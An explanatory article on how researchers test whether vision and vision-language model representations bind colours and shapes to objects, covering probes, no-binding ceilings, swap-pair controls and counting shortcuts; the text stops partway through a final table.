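# Testing whether scene representations bind attributes to objects

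## Background: objects, attributes and probes

In psychology and neural network research, binding means representing which attributes belong to the same object. An attribute is a property such as a colour or a shape; many papers call it a feature or a concept. Suppose scene A has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and scene B has the same shapes in the same places but with their colours swapped. A researcher records an image-recognition network's internal activity on each scene and builds four detectors that read this activity, one each for red, blue, squares and circles anywhere in the scene. All four detectors output "yes" on both scenes.

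| Question about the picture | Scene A: red square, blue circle | Scene B: blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Any red? | yes | yes |
| Any blue? | yes | yes |
| Any square? | yes | yes |
| Any circle? | yes | yes |
| A red square? | yes | no |
| A blue square? | no | yes |

Even if the four detectors are right on every picture, their outputs will not distinguish these two scenes. Counting does not help either, because each scene has one red thing, one blue thing, one square and one circle. A representation that carries only this information is a bag of attributes. The network may well represent more than this, but the four detectors cannot show it, since they would score just as well if it did not.

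Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, write the difference as two lists of ones and zeros. Their feature code *F* has one entry for each attribute, and their object code *O* has one entry for each possible object. With the attributes in the order red, blue, square, circle, both scenes have *F* = (1, 1, 1, 1). With the objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, scene A has *O* = (1, 0, 0, 1) and scene B has *O* = (0, 1, 1, 0). The object code determines the feature code, since a picture with a red square in it has red in it, but different object codes can give the same feature code. Two object codes fit *F* = (1, 1, 1, 1) if the picture holds exactly two objects, and seven fit without that limit.

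### Activations and probes

A neural network receives an image as pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, using weights learned in training. These numbers are called activations, and a list of them from one point in the network is an activation vector, often several hundred numbers long or more. The vector represents the picture to the extent that it carries information about what the picture shows. Information about a property such as red may lie in a weighted sum of many activations rather than in any single one.

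A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activation vector while the network itself stays frozen. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes

*p*(red | *z*) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *z* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher runs many labelled pictures through the network, stores the vector for each, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels.

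A probe with a thousand weights can memorise a few hundred pictures, so it should be judged on pictures that were not used in training. Huang and colleagues trained their probes on 39,200 synthetic pictures and used 9,800 for validation and 9,800 for the final test. They made sure that no feature code or object code appeared in more than one of these sets, so a probe could not succeed by recalling a combination from training.

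Accuracy also needs a baseline. In those pictures six of the eight colours and six of the eight shapes are always present, so a probe that always outputs "present" is right in 75% of cases. Huang and colleagues therefore report error reduction, which is (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so an accuracy of 90% becomes an error reduction of 60%. This baseline uses no information from the picture. The relevant comparison for binding is instead the no-binding ceiling, the best score that a perfect bag of attributes could reach on the same test. Depending on how the researcher composes the pictures, that ceiling may be higher than the score of a constant guess or equal to it.

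A successful probe shows that information is decodable, but Huang and colleagues note that the model may still not use it. A probe may also miss information that is present. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, while the pairing of colour with shape might be encoded in products of activations. Huang and colleagues therefore compare linear probes with quadratic probes, which compute such products, and with small deep networks.

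### The vectors that researchers probe

A vision transformer divides an image into small squares called patches and represents each patch with a vector called a patch token. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 256 patch tokens. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others through a step called attention. A late-layer token over a red square can therefore contain information about a blue circle on the other side of the image.

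Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, which corresponds to no patch and summarizes the image. A scene embedding is a single vector that represents a whole image or sentence, such as CLS or the average of all the patch tokens. Many training methods compare images using only this summary vector, whereas vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, usually take all the patch tokens as input.

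Two models recur in this research. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. Meta's DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on images without captions or labels.

With CLIP, one can test for objects without a probe by comparing the image's vector with the vector for the words "red square". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point the same way. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) use this comparison to define binding by a model's behaviour. A model has concept recognition if every attribute value in the scene scores higher than every absent value of the same kind. It has object recognition if every object in the scene scores higher than every absent combination, and binding requires both. On scene A, "red square"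 and "blue circle" must each outscore "red circle" and "blue square". Uselis and colleagues call this cross-modal binding and distinguish it from uni-modal binding, where the pairing can be recovered only by training a probe on the image vectors or the text vectors separately.

Some designers build the separation of objects into the network. An object-centric model describes a scene with a fixed set of vectors called slots, each meant to hold one object. If a slot does hold one whole object, its colour and its shape go together because they sit in the same vector. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguish several ways to set slots up:

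- Instance slots are interchangeable. They are the most general, but the model then needs some way to stop every slot from taking the same content.
- Sequential slots fill one after another, typically with attention moving to a different object at each step.
- Spatial slots belong to fixed positions in the image, so an object that moves may change slot.
- Category slots belong to kinds of object, and a model that uses them cannot hold two objects of the same kind.

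Patch tokens resemble spatial slots, though nothing in a standard vision transformer obliges a patch to match an object.

Language models split text into words or pieces of words and keep a vector for each piece at every layer. In "a red square and a blue circle", the words "red" and "square" have separate vectors, so the model must link them to use the pairing later. Uselis and colleagues cite mechanistic studies that found binding IDs, components that provide this link by marking related words as a pair.

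### Origins in psychology and neuroscience

Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and the debate in neuroscience to Peter Milner in 1974 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. Von der Malsburg later called the problem the superposition catastrophe. If a brain has separate cells for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear activates the same four cells as a green apple beside a red pear. A dedicated cell for each combination would distinguish the two scenes, but the number of cells needed grows quickly. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 attribute cells or 64 combination cells, and adding eight sizes raises these to 24 and 512. Milner and von der Malsburg instead proposed that the cells for one object's attributes fire in synchrony.

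*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980), the central work in psychology, proposed that people register colours, orientations and other simple attributes in parallel across the whole visual field, and that focused attention, moving from place to place, is the "glue" that joins them into objects. One of its experiments anticipates the controls that modern probing studies need. Six people searched cards bearing 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The distractors were brown Ts and green Xs in nearly equal numbers. In one condition the target was a green T, so any card with several letters contained both a green letter and a T, whether or not it contained the target. In the other condition the target was a blue letter or an S, so a single attribute was enough to detect it.

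Search for the green T slowed by about 60 milliseconds for each extra letter, as if people checked the letters one at a time. When the blue letter or the S was present, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds. The distractors were the same in both conditions, so their variety cannot explain the difference. Later findings made this contrast less sharp. Treisman reports in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that people find some combinations much faster when the attributes are easy to tell apart, and suggests that they may then reject a whole set of distractors by one attribute.

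The theory also predicted that when attention cannot reach each object, people will mistakenly combine attributes from different objects. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, give the example of someone who sees a green rose in a red vase when the rose is red and its leaves are green. In their experiment, people saw a brief display of coloured letters and digits, and had to report the digits first and then the letters with their colours. By Treisman's later account, people put a colour with the wrong letter on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct pair. Under load, people mostly lost the pairing, making these swaps more often than they reported a colour or letter that had not been on the card. This comparison matters more than the raw error rate because poor eyesight or guessing should also produce reports of absent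 attributes.

The reason they lost it is less certain. *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* points out that the 1982 comparison changed not only attention but also exposure time, uncertainty about position and the delay before the report. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers a different explanation, that the double task was too complex to do at once, and adds that the experimenters had adjusted the display time to make it hard. Both objections concern the role of attention, not the observation that a person can report the right attributes in the wrong combinations.

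Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain needs to solve a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the problem arises from assuming that separate brain areas handle colour, shape and motion, whereas recordings show neurons that respond to several attributes at once. They consider the synchrony account largely refuted, since synchronised firing is too weak to link neurons more than a few millimetres apart. They also cite deep networks, which see well without separating attributes and then rejoining them. They may be right about the mechanism, but scenes A and B still differ only in how their attributes are paired, so any system that tells them apart must encode that difference somehow, whether it joins separate attributes or never separates them.

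Greff and colleagues raised the question for artificial networks in general. They argued that the underlying reason networks generalise less well than people is that they cannot flexibly combine information spread across their units. Their paper is a survey in support of this argument and does not measure whether a given trained network binds. It does, however, divide the problem into parts, which helps clarify the ambiguous word "binding".

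### Grouping regions and pairing attributes

"Binding" can mean finding which regions of an image belong to the same object, or finding which attributes do. Greff and colleagues use "segregation" for dividing the input into objects and "representation" for keeping each object's information separate.

Scenes A and B both have a square on the left and a circle on the right, with the same outlines in the same places. The correct map of which pixels belong together is therefore identical for both scenes. Even if a model drew that map perfectly, we could not tell from the map alone which scene it came from.

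Human vision has a related limitation. Treisman describes displays in which people immediately see the boundary between red and green shapes, or between circles and triangles. They struggle to find the boundary when one side has green circles and red triangles and the other has red circles and green triangles. Early visual grouping in people seems to rely on single attributes and make little use of their combinations.

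Huang and colleagues make the same distinction for vision transformers. Earlier work had shown that these models represent which patches belong together, but left open whether they also represent which attributes belong together. Grouping is still relevant evidence, because a model that represents which patches make up the square, and the colour of each patch, has enough information to determine that the square is red. Testing whether the pairing can be read from the model's activations requires a separate measurement.

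## What a representation without binding can still score

The simplest code with no binding assigns a fixed vector to every attribute and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of all the attributes in it. Write *u*(red) for the vector assigned to red, and likewise for the others. Scene A, with its red square and blue circle, and scene B, with its blue square and red circle, then become

*z*(A) = [*u*(red) + *u*(square)] + [*u*(blue) + *u*(circle)]

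*z*(B) = [*u*(blue) + *u*(square)] + [*u*(red) + *u*(circle)]

The brackets mark the objects, but a sum does not depend on brackets or order, so *z*(A) and *z*(B) are the same vector. Scenes A and B form a swap pair, meaning two scenes that have the same attributes in the same numbers but combine them differently into objects. The same is true of every swap pair, however many objects the scenes have, because each attribute's vector appears the same number of times in both sums. Adding vectors for "left" and "right" leaves the two sums equal, since each scene has one object on each side.

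No probe of any size can distinguish scenes A and B, because a probe is a function of *z*, and *z* is the same for both. If a question has different answers for A and B, the probe gets at most one of them right. Randomizing its answers doesn't improve its average accuracy, because it would have the same chance of answering "red" for both scenes. The same limit applies to later layers of the model if they receive only *z*.

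A vector can be a sum and still bind, though. Uselis and colleagues distinguish adding a vector for each attribute from adding a vector for each object. Suppose the vector for a red square is *u*(red) + *u*(square) + *w*(red square), where *w* is whatever the combination contributes beyond its two attributes. The attribute vectors cancel, and the difference between the scenes is

*z*(A) − *z*(B) = *w*(red square) + *w*(blue circle) − *w*(blue square) − *w*(red circle)

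If this is not zero, some probe can distinguish A from B. All of the pairing information is in the *w* terms, which may be small compared with the attribute vectors. So a vector may still bind attributes to objects even if the attributes account for most of its variance.

### The no-binding ceiling

The no-binding ceiling is the best score a perfect bag of attributes can reach, and for simple scenes we can calculate it by counting. If a scene has *n* objects with *n* different colours and *n* different shapes, there are *n*! ways to pair the colours with the shapes, which we assume are equally likely. All of these pairings give the same list of attributes, so the bag can't distinguish them. Each colour is equally likely to belong to the square, so whichever one a probe names for the square is right with probability 1/*n*. A description of the whole scene is right with probability 1/*n*!.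 The bag is therefore missing log₂ *n*! bits of information about which colour goes with which shape.

| Objects | Possible pairings | Ceiling for "what colour is the square?" | Ceiling for the whole scene | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 2.58 bits |
| 6 | 720 | 16.7% | 0.14% | 9.49 bits |

With two objects, the colour assigned to one determines the colour of the other, so the accuracy ceilings for single objects and whole scenes are equal. In larger scenes they differ widely. The expected number of correctly described objects is *n* × 1/*n* = 1 for a scene of any size, so a bag of attributes still gets one object right, on average, in a picture of six.

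In a two-object scene with colours drawn from a palette of eight, the right baseline for the probe is 1/2. A perfect bag rules out the six absent colours, and a guess between the remaining two is right half the time. A probe that names the square's colour in 50% of scenes therefore gives no evidence of binding, even though it does four times better than the 1/8 expected from guessing without the picture. The ceiling without binding does not depend on the size of the palette. With a hundred colours, it would still be 50%, while the score for a blind guess would fall to 1%.

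A score below the ceiling is harder to interpret, because real models also misidentify colours. Suppose a probe gives the square's own colour in 45% of scenes, the circle's colour in 5%, and a colour absent from the picture in the other 50%. Its 45% accuracy is below the ceiling, but when it gives a colour that is present, it is right nine times in ten, whereas a bag would give an even split. The model therefore binds well but often gets the colour itself wrong. Treisman and Schmidt drew the same distinction between binding errors and feature errors in people.

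A representation without binding can score much higher on yes/no questions. Suppose each scene has two objects, with two different colours and two different shapes drawn at random from eight of each, and the question is whether there is a red square. Half of the test scenes contain one and the rest are random scenes that do not, so a constant answer scores 50%. A probe on a perfect bag of attributes can answer "yes" whenever something is red and something is square. It is right on every scene with a red square, and it errs only when the red object and the square are different objects, which happens in 1 in 31 of the scenes without a red square. The probe therefore scores 61/62, or 98.4%, without any binding, even though it was trained on the conjunction itself and the answers were balanced.

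Huang and colleagues lower the best score a bag can reach by putting many objects in each scene. Each scene has six of eight colours, six of eight shapes, and 18 of the 36 objects these could form. A bag rules out 28 of the 64 possible objects and leaves 36, half of which are present. Answering "present" for those 36 and "absent" for the rest gives 18 + 28 = 46 correct answers out of 64, or 71.9%. Answering "absent" for all 64 also gives 46, so a bag has no advantage over a constant guess in this test.

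A no-binding ceiling has to account for everything the probe receives, not only the model's activations. In this study, the probe for each object also receives the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. With a bag and a running tally of those answers, the remaining problem is equivalent to guessing each card in a shuffled deck of 18 red and 18 black cards after seeing all the earlier ones. The best strategy gets about 21 cards right on average instead of 18, which raises the ceiling for the 64 answers to about 77%.

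### Codes that keep the pairing

*Products of attribute vectors.* Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed binding two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The result, their tensor product, is a table of numbers, and a scene is the sum of its objects' tables. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The tables for the two scenes are then:

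| | Scene A: square | Scene A: circle | Scene B: square | Scene B: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The code already contains the products, so a linear probe can detect a red square by reading a single entry. That entry would be 2 if the scene had two red squares.

Attribute vectors usually have many active entries, and the probe then needs a weighted sum of the table. Multiplying the table for scene A by the vector for red gives

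square × (red · red) + circle × (blue · red)

If the colour vectors have length one and are orthogonal, the first dot product is 1, the second is 0, and the result is exactly the vector for square. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) works through this kind of retrieval. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) adds that retrieval also works with vectors that aren't orthogonal, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others and the readout uses suitably adjusted vectors in place of the originals.

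Exact binding with a tensor product takes a lot of space, since binding three vectors of 100 numbers each requires a million entries. Smaller schemes exist, but *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) proves that if a binding operation respects addition, its output is a linear function of the tensor product. Any such scheme is therefore at best a compressed version of the tensor product, and a linear probe can read it to the extent that the compression keeps the relevant entries distinct. Products can also arise through training. Uselis and colleagues found that, among the encoders they trained from scratch, those that bind new combinations are best described by products of attributes.

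Some products fail to bind attributes to objects. Smolensky gives the example of four two-letter strings, ax, bx, ay and by, in a code that binds each letter to its position. Adding the codes for ax and by gives the same total as adding those for bx and ay. If a and b are colours and x and y are shapes, the two sums represent the two scenes of a swap pair. Binding "red" to the label "colour" and "square" to the label "shape" therefore produces another bag. The product has to join the colour to the shape, or join both to something that identifies the object.

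A slot model can keep *u*(red) + *u*(square) in one vector and *u*(blue) + *u*(circle) in another. When a slot holds a single object, adding its attribute vectors doesn't mix them with another object's. If the square always occupies the first slot, a linear probe can read its colour there.

If the order of the slots varies from picture to picture, a linear probe cannot reliably separate scenes A and B. Its score is *w*₁ · *s*₁ + *w*₂ · *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the slots and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the probe's weights. The average over the two possible orders is ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂) · (*s*₁ + *s*₂), and *s*₁ + *s*₂ is the additive code, which is the same for both scenes. A and B therefore have the same average score, so no threshold can separate both orders of A from both orders of B.

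A quadratic probe can separate the two scenes by multiplying a measure of redness by a measure of squareness within each slot and adding the results, which gives 1 for scene A and 0 for scene B. An attention probe instead learns a query vector *q*, gives each slot *s* a weight proportional to exp(*q* · *s*), and reads the weighted average. If *q* points towards "square", nearly all the weight falls on the slot with the square, and a linear readout can then recover its colour. With equal weights, the probe would read the plain average of the slots, which is a bag of attributes again.

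A code can give attributes that go together a shared tag instead of separating the objects. Greff and colleagues describe artificial neurons whose activity has a size and an angle. The size represents how strongly an attribute is present, and neurons at similar angles form a group. In scene A, red and square might have an angle of 0° while blue and circle have 180°. Only the agreement between angles matters, so all of them can shift by the same amount from one picture to the next.

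A quadratic probe can read this code, because multiplying the activity for red by the activity for square gives a term that depends on the difference between their angles. The cosine of that difference is 1 if the tags match and −1 if they are opposite. A linear probe cannot read the code in general, because adding 180° to every angle reverses the sign of each weighted sum, so the two scenes again have the same average score. If each attribute has its own vector, as words do in a language model, an attention probe can also detect matching tags.

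Tags have two practical weaknesses. A researcher who records only the sizes and discards the angles will see a bag of features, even if the model binds perfectly. The grouping is also ambiguous when two objects share a feature, as Greff and colleagues note. If two red objects were tagged at 0° and 180°, their contributions to the neuron for red would cancel.

*Storage by location.* A vision model can keep colour and shape information for each place in the image, as a grid of patch tokens may do. Location then serves as the slot number. A linear probe on the whole grid can decode the colour at a given place, but it cannot reliably decode the square's colour if the square moves around. A quadratic probe can multiply redness by squareness at each place and add up the products. An unrestricted quadratic probe on a grid of 256 tokens with 1,000 numbers each (256,000 numbers in total) would need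 about 65 billion weights. An attention probe needs far fewer because it shares weights across places by using the same query everywhere.

All of this assumes that information about the shape is available at the location. A patch in the middle of a large red square is entirely red, so its token can represent "square" only if earlier layers have brought in information from the square's edges.

| Code | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Attention probe |
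|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of attribute vectors | fails | fails | fails |
| Products of colour and shape | works | works | one vector, so nothing to select |
| Slots in a fixed order | works | works | works |
| Slots in a varying order | fails | works | works |
| Tags that change between pictures | fails | works | works if attributes have separate vectors |
| Attributes stored by location | reads a fixed place only | works, at great size | works |

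The quadratic probe fails on the additive code because it multiplies every attribute by every other, so both scenes produce red with square and red with circle. A linear probe's failure is much weaker evidence for a bag of attributes, because Huang and colleagues found that the pairing information in DINOv2's CLS vector is largely quadratic.

### Whether the probe does the binding

If a probe beats the no-binding ceiling on new pictures, the activations must contain some information about how attributes are paired, because a probe cannot create information that its input lacks. But the model may not have combined the attributes itself. Suppose one part of a model holds a map of colours and another part holds a map of shapes, and the model never combines them. A quadratic probe can still detect a red square by multiplying the two maps at each location. Researchers disagree about whether such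 a model binds.

Huang and colleagues define binding information broadly, as the information a representation contains about which objects are present, however it encodes them. Tensor products, slots and any other decodable scheme all qualify. This helps when studying trained networks, because nobody knows in advance which code a network uses, and a narrow test could miss an unfamiliar one. They also give a reason to use powerful probes, by proving that a probe's expected loss is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty about the objects. With enough test data to measure that loss accurately, a better probe brings the estimate closer to the true amount of information but cannot push it above that amount.

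Huang and colleagues treat the objects as fully determined by the scene. If an image shows every object clearly, its raw pixels therefore contain all of the binding information, so even unprocessed camera output counts as perfect binding under this definition. The measure is still useful for showing how much of the information in its input a model has kept, but it cannot show that the model has organised that information into objects.

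Greff and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a network must perform binding afresh for each new input. An object's attributes should also act as a unit, all changing together when the object appears or disappears. Separate maps of colour and shape would not meet this standard just because a probe can line them up. Patch tokens are a less clear case, since they resemble the survey's spatial slots.

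Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that restricting the test to linear probes is not a sufficient safeguard, even though a linear probe does little computation of its own. They prove that a linear probe can recover a broad class of properties to any desired accuracy from a large enough set of random features. In a simulation with two hidden variables, an untrained network only about 100 units wide was enough for almost perfect linear decoding.

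Another test used drawn scenes with four people and two animals, and measured how much of the variation in the figures' positions a linear probe could explain. The pretrained vision transformer DINOv3 reached 0.91 out of 1, the same architecture with random weights reached 0.66, and raw images of 32 by 32 pixels reached 0.995. A linear probe can therefore do very well on an input that no model has processed. The pixel vectors were four times as long as DINOv3's, which gave the probe more numbers to work with. This strengthens the point that a probe can score well because its input is rich.

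These scores are for positions, and each figure stays in its own lane, so the task hardly tests binding. Kutluozen and colleagues test it more directly with two cartoon faces that can appear anywhere in the picture, each with independently chosen attributes. The probe has to report the attributes of the left face and of the right face. Its score stays below about 0.45 for every attribute, even with the pretrained model. They conclude that the model does not bind reliably under a single linear readout. This limit matters because, if the model stores colour by location, a weighted sum is not enough to find the left face and then read its colour. The low scores therefore don't show whether the attributes are unbound or bound in a form that this probe cannot read.

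Running the same probe on the pixels and on an untrained copy of the model would show how much the training contributed. If an attention probe recovers the objects equally well from the pixels, the untrained copy and the trained model, its success is no evidence that the model learned to bind. The model could at least use a pairing that an attention probe finds, because the next layer of a transformer can select a patch by attention in much the same way. That is much less certain for a pairing that only a deep network can extract. To find out whether the model actually relies on a pairing, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes to match.

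## Scenes and controls that make unbound attributes fail

The smallest test that a bag of attributes cannot pass has four pictures. Scenes A and B each appear in both left-right orders, and the question for every picture is whether it contains a red square.

| Picture | Left colour | Left shape | Right colour | Right shape | Red square? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | red | square | blue | circle | yes |
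| A2 | blue | circle | red | square | yes |
| B1 | blue | square | red | circle | no |
| B2 | red | circle | blue | square | no |

All four pictures contain the same attributes in the same numbers, so the attributes alone cannot determine the answer. Knowing only the colour or only the shape of the object on one side is also not enough. The left object is red in both A1, where the answer is yes, and B2, where it is no. It is a square in A1 and B1, which also have opposite answers. The same problem arises with the right object. The colour and shape of the left object together determine the answer, which is yes for a red square or a blue circle and no for a blue square or a red circle.

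Let *c* be +1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue, and let *s* be +1 if it is a square and −1 if it is a circle. The answer is yes exactly when *c* × *s* = 1. A linear probe that receives *c* and *s* separately cannot get all four pictures right because its average score is the same for the A pictures as for the B pictures. It fails on slots in a varying order for the same reason.

A linear probe can still get three of the four pictures right. The rule "yes if *c* + *s* > 1" accepts A1, rejects B1 and B2, and misses only A2. A model that keeps separate maps of colours and shapes could therefore reach 75% under a linear probe, while a perfect bag stays at 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the four pictures alone would not find this rule, because the loss is lowest when the probe gives every picture a probability of 1/2, but a slightly uneven training set could produce it.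 If a set counts as correct only when all four answers are right, the linear probe scores zero, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply *c* by *s*, still passes.

The circle and the square also need equal areas. A circle as wide as the square covers only 78.5% of the square's area, so A1 and A2 would have more red than blue, and B1 and B2 would have more blue than red. A model that encodes only the total amount of red could then answer correctly without representing any shapes, and averaging patch tokens produces roughly this kind of total. Making the circle's diameter 1.13 times the side of the square equalises the areas.

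### What each control removes

Matching the marginals makes red and squares as common when the answer is no as when it is yes, which removes the shortcut that let a bag score 98.4% on the red-square question. Shortcuts that use pairs of attributes can remain. Suppose the "yes" scenes pair a red square with either a blue circle or a green triangle, while the "no" scenes contain either a red triangle and a blue square or a red circle and a green square. Red and square are always present, and each of the other four attributes appears half the time under both answers. But scenes with blue also contain a circle when the answer is yes and a triangle when it is no, so a quadratic probe on a perfect bag gets every scene right.

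The two scenes in a swap pair have the same complete list of attributes but assign them to different objects, so nothing computed from the list alone can distinguish them. Huang, Li and colleagues designed a diagnostic dataset of such image pairs in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*. Benchmarks that swap words between captions apply the same idea to text.

Scoring both members of a pair together removes a different false positive, which can arise because many tests include scenes with no partner, where some other clue may raise accuracy. On a test made up entirely of swap pairs, a bag averages no more than 50%, so ordinary accuracy is not misleading. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a perfect bag with a fixed rule scores zero, because it gives the same answer to both scenes. Independent guesses among *C* equally likely answers score 1/*C*², or 25% for yes/no questions.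 *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports results for a linear probe on an image encoder's summary vector in cluttered scenes. The probe named the target correctly in 41% to 59% of ordinary scenes but got both members of a pair right only 2.8% of the time, the rate expected from independent guesses among six answers.

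Drawing each scene in both orders prevents position from revealing which shape has which colour. With A1 and B1 alone, the square is always on the left, so "red on the left" means "red square" and a map of colours is enough. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) points out a similar shortcut in PUG:SPAR, a set of computer-rendered scenes with two animals. In the part used in the paper, the left animal is always blue or covered in grass, and the right animal is always red or made of stone. A probe can tell what the lion looks like from which side it is on and whether the picture is of the blue-and-red type or the grass-and-stone type, without ever linking a colour to an animal. The researchers therefore built PUG:SPARE, in which colour does not depend on position.

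A test can also vary an attribute so that it carries no clue. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tests whether encoders link shapes to positions. The model has to pick the picture with the same arrangement as a query picture, among alternatives built from the same parts. If the query uses red and green, the target uses blue and yellow, so the model can't match them by colour.

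They paired this with an easier test of whether two pictures have the same arrangement. One version of DINOv2 scored 74.6% on the easier test and 30.2% on the matching test. The two tests have different chance levels, so the size of the gap means little, but the easier test helps to interpret a failure on the matching test. A model at chance on both, as several versions of CLIP were on the yes/no test, may not represent the arrangement in a form the tests can detect.

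### Holding out conjunctions

Researchers hold some combinations out of training so that a probe cannot succeed by memorizing them, but "unseen combinations" can refer to two very different tests.

Koishigarina and colleagues used CLEVR-style scenes of two simple three-dimensional objects, which differed in shape and could each be any of eight colours. They put 19 of the 192 possible combinations in the test set. A test scene might pair a brown cube with a red cylinder, a combination missing from training, but the probe had already seen brown cubes in other pairs, such as with a blue sphere. In an earlier dataset, Lewis and colleagues instead held out all brown cubes, so no training scene contained one.

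Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear adjustment of CLIP's caption vectors to make them match the right images. It scored 1.29% on the dataset that withholds whole conjunctions from training, but 94.3% when they reshuffled the same data so that every conjunction appeared in training. They argue that the stricter split tests both binding and the separate problem of generalising to new combinations.

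A probe can fail on held-out conjunctions even when the model binds attributes to objects. For example, a model could give each conjunction its own vector, unrelated to the vectors for the others. It would bind perfectly, but a probe trained without brown cubes could not recognise the vector for one. Passing on held-out conjunctions is stronger evidence of binding than passing on familiar ones, because it shows that the model encodes the pairing in a way that carries over from one conjunction to another.

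The stricter test also needs a suitable probe. If there are no brown cubes in training, a classifier trained only to name the colour of cubes never sees the label "brown", so it will fail whatever the model represents. A separate detector for each conjunction will also fail, because it has no brown cubes to learn from. The probe has to reuse what it learned about brown from other shapes and about cubes from other colours. Huang and colleagues tried a quadratic probe with weights shared in this way on DINOv2, but they used it to study the form of the code, not to test unseen conjunctions.

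Swap partners should stay in the same split. A bag gives both partners the same vector, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the answer for the first will be wrong on the second. A bag can then score well below 50%, which makes 50% the wrong baseline.

### Distractors that share an attribute

In larger scenes, how hard the test is depends on the other objects, as it did in Treisman and Gelade's letter search. A probe can find a red sphere among green spheres by detecting red, but detecting red is not enough if the scene also contains red cubes. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, ran both versions on four models, including GPT-4o. All four were perfect in the easy version with any number of distractors. In the harder version, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell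 as the number grew.

Distractors that share no attributes with the target crowd the scene but do little to test binding. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports a search task that mixed these with distractors that shared an attribute with the target. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to the distractors that shared an attribute. Its vectors for two objects were also moderately similar when the objects shared one attribute, and less similar when they shared none. Partial matches are therefore the most likely source of confusion.

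Campbell and colleagues count opportunities for binding errors as triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one attribute and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and someone who mixes up the pairings may report a yellow X. Scenes with the same number of objects can have quite different numbers of triplets, so reporting only the number of objects leaves out much of what makes binding difficult.

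### The counting loophole in conjunction search

The search for a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes looks like a good test of binding, since the target's color and shape both appear among the distractors. In the version by Campbell and colleagues, each image has between 4 and 50 distractors, each a green sphere or a red cube with equal probability, and half of the images also contain a red sphere. Koishigarina and colleagues adapted the task to CLIP's image vectors. They argued that a bag of attributes would encode the frequent ones (green, sphere, red and cube) and hardly change when a red sphere was added.

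However, it would change in a completely regular way. Let *r* be the number of red cubes and *g* the number of green spheres.

| | Red objects | Green objects | Spheres | Cubes | Red objects minus cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the target | *r* | *g* | *g* | *r* | 0 |
| With the target | *r* + 1 | *g* | *g* + 1 | *r* | 1 |

Without the target, every red object is a cube and every cube is red, so the number of red objects equals the number of cubes. Adding the red sphere increases the number of red objects by one and leaves the number of cubes unchanged. A linear probe can therefore subtract the number of cubes from the number of red objects and answer "yes" if the result exceeds 1/2. This gives the right answer on every image, whatever the number and proportion of distractors, even though a bag with counts doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. If all the images have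 the same number of distractors, the probe can answer from the total number of objects alone.

A bag that records only which attributes are present does much worse, though it can beat chance in small scenes. All *n* distractors are of one type with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, and in that case the target adds a new attribute to the scene. The bag's maximum accuracy is therefore 1/2 + (1/2)ⁿ, which is 56.25% for four distractors and practically 50% for ten.

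Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on 800 images for each number of objects and tested them on 100. Accuracy stayed above 80% for scenes of up to 35 objects. A network with random weights stayed at chance, as did CLIP when choosing between captions. A linear readout of CLIP's image vector can therefore detect the change, but either binding or counting would make that possible.

The size of the change does not distinguish the two explanations either. If the vector represents proportions instead of totals, the share of red objects minus the share of cubes is 1/(*n* + 1) when the target is present, or 1/36 with 35 distractors. A probe can amplify a small, consistent difference, but noise will obscure the difference more as *n* grows, so counting also predicts that accuracy falls in crowded scenes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes on whole-image vectors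 rose and fell with the number of distractors of each type, which is some evidence that probes do use counts.

Replacing two objects in the scene, instead of adding one, fixes this problem. A red sphere and a green cube in the original scene become a red cube and a green sphere, and the other objects stay the same.

| Scene | Red objects | Green objects | Spheres | Cubes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
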